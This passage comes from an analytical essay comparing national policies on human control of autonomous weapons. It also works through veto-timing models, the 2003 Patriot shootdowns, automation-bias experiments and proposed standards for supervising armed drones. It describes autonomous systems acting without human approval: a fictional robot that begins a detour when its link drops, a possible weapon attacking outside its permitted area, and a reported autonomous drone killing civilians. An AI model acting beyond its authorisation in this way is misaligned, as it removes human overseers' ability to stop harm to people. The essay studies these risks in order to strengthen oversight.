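Chinese official writing describes warfare as passing through three stages: mechanised, "informationized" and "intelligentized". Networks and data dominate the second stage, and AI and unmanned machines dominate the third. The government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress that China would speed up its development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

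China's target dates are for its armed forces as a whole. It aims to complete their modernisation by 2035 and to have a world-class military by the middle of the century. The government has not said in these texts which decisions a machine should make by either date.

China's clearest statements on human control come from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In 2018 China said that a weapon counts as a lethal autonomous weapon only if it is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns on its own in ways that exceed human expectations. At about the same time, its diplomats supported a ban on using such weapons, but not on developing them.

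China's definition works like the old British one. The ban would not cover a weapon that has an off switch, which fails the third test, or one that does not learn, which fails the fifth. Only machines near the top of the NATO scale, which rewrite their own rules, would meet the fifth test. Weapons that kill indiscriminately are already illegal. China could therefore support the ban and keep every militarily useful weapon.

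In 2022, China proposed separating unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous, but people would have to be able to suspend them at any time. As written, this is stricter than US policy, because the future missile Horowitz describes, which nobody could call back after launch, could satisfy the US directive but not the Chinese proposal.

However, the proposal covered what the world should agree to. China has not published the rules its own officers follow, so outsiders cannot tell whether its forces would have to meet that standard. Analysts have found other ideas in Chinese military journals. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the American researcher Elsa Kania reported that some Chinese officers expected combat to become too fast for human thought to keep up, which would push people out of many decisions. Those were individual officers'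 opinions, and they are very close to what the US Air Force wrote in its Flight Plan.

### Russia: control at the state's discretion

Russia's defence ministry adopted a programme for military robots in 2014 that ran to 2025. Outsiders know it mainly from officials' remarks and press reports. Analysts most often quote a target of making 30% of military equipment robotic by 2025. That target means little without a rule for counting equipment, because a battalion with 31 tanks could pass 30% by adding 14 small drones.

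The robots were less advanced than the target suggested. Russia tried its Uran-9, a small uncrewed tank, in Syria. A remote operator made its decisions, and it stopped working when the operator lost contact with it. In 2018 a researcher from a defence ministry institute reported that the operator had lost control of it 19 times and, among buildings, had to stay within about 300 to 500 metres of it rather than the promised several kilometres. He thought ground robots would need another 10 to 15 years before they could do ordinary combat tasks.

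At the United Nations, Russia has accepted that human control is an important limit, but says that each state should choose the form of control and that direct control is not the only option. In its working papers, it has said that a human operator "or" a higher-level control system should be able to intervene and switch the weapon off, which means the supervisor could be another machine.

Russia also defines an autonomous weapon as an unmanned system "other than ordnance". Ordnance means munitions, so a loitering munition might fall outside the definition even if it chose its own targets. Russia uses a great many loitering munitions. The Financial Times reports that one of them, the Lancet, is thought to strike autonomously with the help of computer vision, but that the extent of human involvement is unclear.

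In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* judged that both Russian and Ukrainian drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. Just over a year later, in July 2026, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, according to press reports cited by Cole and Wilkinson. It was reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. A lack of home-grown AI is unlikely to hold Russia back much, since *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European policy institute cep, reports that the Russian military relies on civilian models that foreign developers have released openly.

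### India and France

India's defence ministry published its *Technology Perspective and Capability Roadmap* in September 2025. It is the foreign document most like the Pentagon's roadmaps, because it covers about 15 years, informs industry of the forces' expected needs, and does not authorise purchases. The equipment it lists includes stealthy strike drones, swarms of loitering munitions, and unmanned vehicles for land and sea, but it does not set policy on who may decide to use force.

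The Indian forces have a separate 2024 framework for judging whether military AI is trustworthy. Its five principles are reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy, and do not include human control. At the United Nations, India has argued that a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would be premature.

France has addressed human control more directly. In 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee said France should renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons but could use partially autonomous ones under certain conditions. It described fully autonomous weapons as able to change their own operating rules and act without any assessment by the human command. Renouncing them would hardly restrict real weapons. The loitering munition with a fixed list of targets, for example, does not rewrite its rules, so France could still buy it. The conditions on partially autonomous weapons, such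 as requiring commanders to set the weapon's targets, area and duration, restrict real weapons more.

### The comparison

| Country | Functions to automate | Dates | Decisions reserved to people | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Flying, data analysis, finding and ranking targets | Up to 25 years or more ahead | "Appropriate" judgment over the use of force; senior review of some weapons | Four in 2011, since dropped |
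| United Kingdom | Flying, finding targets, matching them to weapons | 2026-27 for the first targeting software; 2030 for many vehicles | "Context-appropriate" involvement; a minister wanted exceptions (press) | None in weapons policy |
| Ukraine | Terminal guidance, navigation without GPS, recognising targets | In use now | The decision to strike; some drones choose targets when jammed (press) | Five, from a company |
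| China | "Unmanned, intelligent" combat in general | 2035 and mid-century, for the whole force | Power to suspend the weapon, in a UN proposal; own rules not public | Acceptable and unacceptable |
| Russia | Combat robots and drones | 2025, for a programme known mainly from the press | Some human control, in a form the state chooses | None in its UN papers |
| India | Strike drones, swarms, unmanned vehicles | About 15 years from 2025 | Not the subject of the roadmap | No general scale |
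| France | Partial autonomy in weapons | None in the ethics opinion | Setting targets, area and duration | Partial and full |

The British and American standards differ mainly in wording. "Context-appropriate involvement" and "appropriate levels of judgment" both leave the government to decide how much is enough. One substantive difference is that the American standard comes with the senior review. The British, Chinese and French criteria for full autonomy look very different, but each leaves most weapons that could be built outside the ban.

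Other gaps in the table reflect how much each government publishes. China's row has little in it because the government publishes little about its forces, and its officers may well have detailed unpublished rules. The United States looks more eager to automate than its rivals partly because it has been publishing its ambitions for 20 years.

Countries differ on whether a drone that has lost its link may attack a missile launcher that it recognises but no human has seen. US policy allows the attack if senior officials have approved the drone for that use. British policy allows it if the ministry considers the decisions made before launch to be enough. China's proposal would forbid it because nobody could suspend the weapon, while Russia's position would allow it. France's committee would ask whether a commander had set the type of target, the area and the time. Ukraine officially says that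 a human decides on the strike, though on a long flight through jamming that person may have decided half an hour earlier.

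## Does a person who only monitors still decide?

To decide whether a weapon attacks, the person monitoring it needs time to stop it, enough information to judge the target, and the habit of doubting the machine. If any of these is missing, the last real human decision came earlier, perhaps when a commander ordered the launch. The April 2026 targeting doctrine describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor it. Those people would still decide on the actions only if they could meet these conditions.

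The usual objection to on-the-loop control is that autonomy weakens the supervisor's ability to intervene. Armed forces buy autonomy partly for speed, which leaves less time for a veto. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) also summarises earlier research which found that people who watch an automated system can lose track of the situation and then find it harder to step in.

A person monitoring a system may have plenty of time but little to decide. War on the Rocks (2026) described software that filters out alternatives and shows a commander a single "best" target. The commander can reject that target but can't choose a better one that the software has filtered out. Telling the commander to be sceptical would not help much. The article proposed instead that doctrine should require such software to show rival explanations, other targets or its uncertainty, even if this takes longer.

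ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper urging Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, argues that operators are most likely to over-trust autonomy when it is most useful, which is when there is too much data, too little time or no radio link.

### A veto with one second to spare

Suppose an armed drone fires at any truck its software recognises unless a supervisor stops the attack. The supervisor can steer the missile away until three seconds before impact. The times below are invented, except for the ten seconds for examining the picture. That is the longer of two limits that *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) set for identifying an aircraft.

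| Seconds after the truck comes into view | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 | The software recognises the truck and the drone fires |
| 3 | An alert appears on the supervisor's screen |
| 6 | The supervisor turns to the alert |
| 16 | The supervisor finishes examining the picture |
| 17 | The supervisor presses "cancel" |
| 18 | The order reaches the missile |
| 19 | Last moment to steer the missile away |
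| 22 | Impact |

The supervisor succeeds after 14 seconds of work, with one second to spare. If the missile could not change course after launch, the supervisor would already have been unable to stop it when the alert appeared.

If the supervisor has twenty of these drones and each finds something to attack every ten minutes on average, an alert arrives about every 30 seconds. The supervisor is busy less than half the time. But if the alerts come at random and the supervisor takes them in order, about 45% of them have to wait longer than the one spare second, and the supervisor can't stop those attacks. With a single drone, about 2% of alerts have to wait that long.

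Convoys make this worse. If five drones fire at five trucks at the same moment, the supervisor can stop only the first missile. The fifth missile will have hit its truck 37 seconds before the supervisor gets to its alert.

A designer could fix most of this by making each drone wait 30 seconds before firing. Only about 3% of the randomly timed attacks would then come too fast for the supervisor. But the buyer would lose much of the speed that justified the autonomy, and some trucks would escape.

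If the drones instead needed approval to attack, an overloaded supervisor would lose targets rather than let unchecked attacks through. But the fan-out formula counts the waiting time the same way in both cases.

A fighter pilot would supervise fewer drones but would also have to fly an aircraft. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a pilot choosing quickly from a drone's list of targets might not notice that one is a civilian aircraft.

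### The Patriot batteries of 2003

Crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles faced this problem during the invasion of Iraq. They shot down one British and one American jet, killing three people, Fox News reported in *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

On 23 March 2003, Patriot's software classified the British jet, a Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to FlightGlobal (2004), British investigators suspected that the Tornado's identification equipment, which answers coded challenges from friendly forces, had lost power without the crew noticing. They also listed Patriot's classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training as key factors.

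Patriot operators had little independent information. They saw the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen (MIT Technology Review), so an operator who doubted a classification could not look at the aircraft to check. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that a battery might also be "very much alone", with poor links to other radars and sometimes to its own headquarters.

The Board reported that Patriot was largely automatic and that its operators were "trained to trust the system's software". It thought such a design would be necessary under heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

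With those numbers, even software that mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. An operator who had learned to trust the alarms would have no obvious way to tell which ones were false.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements, which matches two aircraft out of eleven targets. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that suggests one reason the crews missed the errors. Their officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied".

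The Patriot shootdowns are strong evidence that having a trained person monitor an automatic weapon is not enough. They are weaker evidence about how often monitors fail, because the Board found a complex chain of failures and often had too little data to establish the exact causes. The Board still recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

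### Do people trust the machine too much?

Researchers use the term "automation bias" for relying on a machine more than is warranted, and "algorithm aversion" for the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn looked for both in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to judge from features such as the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with parts of the picture hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied at random whether the advice was right.

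Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from the algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those who knew a bit more, and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But taking advice may have been sensible, since participants got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right on average, barely better than chance.

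Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed an algorithm to a wrong answer in 3.9% of all trials that included one, against 9.0% for the civilians. Counting only the trials in which the algorithm was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

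The cadets did much better than the civilians and paid more attention to whether their adviser had a record of thorough testing. But a monitor who lets through one error in twelve is still a fairly unreliable safeguard.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably greatly overstates distrust, because it seems to include people who kept an answer that already agreed with the algorithm. Only about half the advice was correct, so 45% of all trials is roughly nine-tenths of the trials with correct advice. Cadets who got 77% of their practice aircraft right can't have needed correcting that often.

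Neither experiment is much like monitoring. Participants gave their own answer first, whereas a supervisor usually sees the machine's answer first. The algorithm was also wrong about half the time, and earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently very accurate. Errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning, may be the most important kind for someone whose only job is to step in when something goes wrong, but the design could not measure them.

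*Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes a more realistic test. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the software's information made participants less ready to approve a strike than the same information from human intelligence officers did. The difference was largest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

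The experiments are good evidence against the common assumption that officers simply defer to AI. But they compared two sources of advice, so they do not show that participants checked either one well enough. Participants also knew that nobody would die. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

Testimony from the war in Gaza, however, suggests that a person can approve a target without really making the decision, though Israel disputes this account. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), an Israeli intelligence officer told reporters of spending about 20 seconds on each proposed target and adding nothing except "a stamp of approval". The targets came from Lavender, a system that reportedly marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants in the war's early weeks. Sources said about one identification in ten was wrong. The Israeli military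 describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says that being listed in it does not make someone a lawful target.

An officer might hurry because there are so many names to check. Checking 37,000 names would take one officer about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the most important human decision was the choice of that level, which commanders made before any officer looked at a name.

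Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of targets than about deference. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back because they could not find or strike everything. Software that produces targets much faster removes that limit. Officers could check every target properly, approve only the lawful ones, and still cause far more destruction than before. This argument is theoretical, as Shereshevsky says, but monitoring targets one at a time does not involve deciding how many attacks are enough.

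### The case for relying on machines more

People can also kill the wrong people because they trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

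Fatigue and overload also slow drone pilots and cause errors (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026, *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*). Software does not get tired, and engineers can test it far more often than they can test a soldier. If a target-recognition program completes 3,000 realistic trials without a mistake, its makers can be 95% confident that it errs less than once in a thousand such trials.

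The argument's weak point is that the result covers only conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy will look for different ones. A software mistake also affects every drone that runs the software, while a tired lieutenant's mistake usually affects only that lieutenant's own decisions.

A human check can also prevent attacks on genuine targets. Suppose software flags 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them wrongly, and a monitor catches half the errors but also rejects 10% of the genuine targets. The monitor prevents ten wrongful attacks and loses 98 real targets. That is clearly worthwhile if the ten vehicles are buses full of civilians, but not if they are abandoned trucks in a desert and the 98 are rocket launchers about to fire on a town.

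People can also exercise control before a weapon is used. A designer can make a weapon that recognises only large military vehicles, and a commander can restrict it to an empty valley for the next 20 minutes. Those limits may prevent more wrongful attacks than a supervisor with ten seconds to examine a picture, and they still work when the radio link fails. But they depend on what the designer and commander knew at the time. If a refugee convoy enters the valley after 15 minutes, a supervisor may be the only person who can notice it.

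Relying on machines might also make people less careful. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a pessimistic view in which soldiers who can blame their software do less to prevent mistakes and may gradually lose the habit of moral judgement. Optimists expect the same software to prevent mistakes that people regularly make when short of time or information.

### A soldier's argument from a mistake

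Ray Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. His article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), begins its argument for human judgement with a case in which that judgement failed.

In August 2009, after 20 hours of fighting in the mountains, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the platoon. The platoon's snipers reported movement, and its machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

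Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor data and pointed out contradictions might have prevented this. But Ramos opposes letting a machine make the final decision in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers can consider context and intent, while Ramos thinks AI only calculates probabilities.

The incident supports the first part of the argument better than the second. It shows that an experienced leader can be wrong when every source agrees, and that a second opinion from software might help. It can't show that a machine would have decided worse, because no machine was there to compare. A firefight in 2009 also provides no evidence about AI to support the claim that more data and computing power will never give it the necessary judgement.

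Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is less clutter and targets are easier to tell apart. But the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns all happened in the air, and an empty sky makes an aircraft easier to detect without necessarily making it easier to identify.

The story is most useful as a description of what being "in the loop" can mean. Ramos gave the order based on other people's reports, much as a supervisor relies on software. He had the formal authority to refuse but no independent view of the target. But he immediately told the commander that he himself had made the decision and was responsible for it, which a machine could not have meaningfully done.

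### From human control to human command

Campaigners and diplomats use "meaningful human control" for a standard that would rule out a merely nominal supervisor. It has no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues draw on earlier studies to list four elements that most versions share:

- Operators have the training and information they need to make sound decisions.
- Someone can intervene, and has enough time to understand the situation first.
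- The system is predictable and reliable, and its makers have tested it extensively.
- People are accountable for it from design to retirement.

The standard addresses the one-second veto, because a cancel button that nobody has time to use would not count. It does not specify how many seconds are enough.

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They argue that such control cancels out the benefits of autonomy, since a machine that must stay under supervision can't work through jamming or act faster than an enemy. Their alternative borrows from mission command, in which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, but let them choose the method. Kate Devitt had already introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, with the idea of instructions written in advance, like those that patients leave for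 their doctors.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers the commander three routes. The commander picks the middle one, tells the robot to put concealment before speed, and asks it to report any change that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a 7% detour. The robot tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through, so it starts the detour without approval. The commander approves it partway through.

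This behaviour is sensible for an ambulance, but a weapon with the same initiative could attack outside the permitted area because the link was down and the target seemed to fit the commander's purpose. The US directive's limits on time and area would rule that out.

Hepworth and colleagues also accept that mutual trust, one of the main principles of mission command, does not apply to machines. A lieutenant who exceeds an order shares the commander's training and can answer for the decision afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues place accountability with the whole unit and the people who designed, tested and deployed the machine. That could work, but an investigator would need to know exactly who set each limit.

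"Human command" better describes operations that nobody can watch. If a ministry promises that somebody is watching, "human control" is a better test of that promise. A ministry could reasonably use both terms, provided it does not promise supervision and then deliver only orders given before launch.

### What a roadmap would have to specify

The Department of Defense recognised part of the problem in its FY2013-2038 roadmap when it asked what principles should help decide "where more oversight and direct human control should be retained" (quoted in AFCEA's *Taking the Man Out of Future Unmanned Military Systems*). But it did not say how much time an operator would have to override a machine.

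The table suggests what a checkable promise of supervision might look like. The numbers are only examples, and different weapons would need different ones.

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Whether silence means yes | The drone holds its fire until the supervisor approves |
| Time | The supervisor has at least 30 seconds to examine each target |
| Workload | One supervisor handles no more than four armed drones or one alert a minute |
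| Information | The screen shows the original image, the software's uncertainty and any competing identification |
| Lost link | The drone may fly home but may not attack |
| Performance | In trials, supervisors stop at least 90% of planted false targets |
| Records | The system logs each alert, what the supervisor saw, and how long the response took |

The performance test matters most, because a supervisor could have 30 seconds, a clear picture and a light workload and still approve everything. False targets would have to be rare, or supervisors would learn to expect them. If testers planted a false target in one of every 100 alerts, they would need 10,000 alerts to present 100 of them. At one alert every 30 seconds, that comes to about 83 hours in a simulator, which is modest by the standards of weapons testing.

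Checking a promise like this from outside would be hard. Arms inspectors have traditionally relied on physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside but could be told apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. AI has no equivalent measurement, and a drone that waits 30 seconds for approval looks the same as one that doesn't wait.

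Auditors would therefore have to inspect the logs and repeat the trials after significant updates. A ministry would have good reason to keep some of the numbers secret, since an enemy who knew that a drone always waited 30 seconds could plan around the delay. But it could publish the categories and give the numbers to Congress's auditors or their equivalents in other countries.
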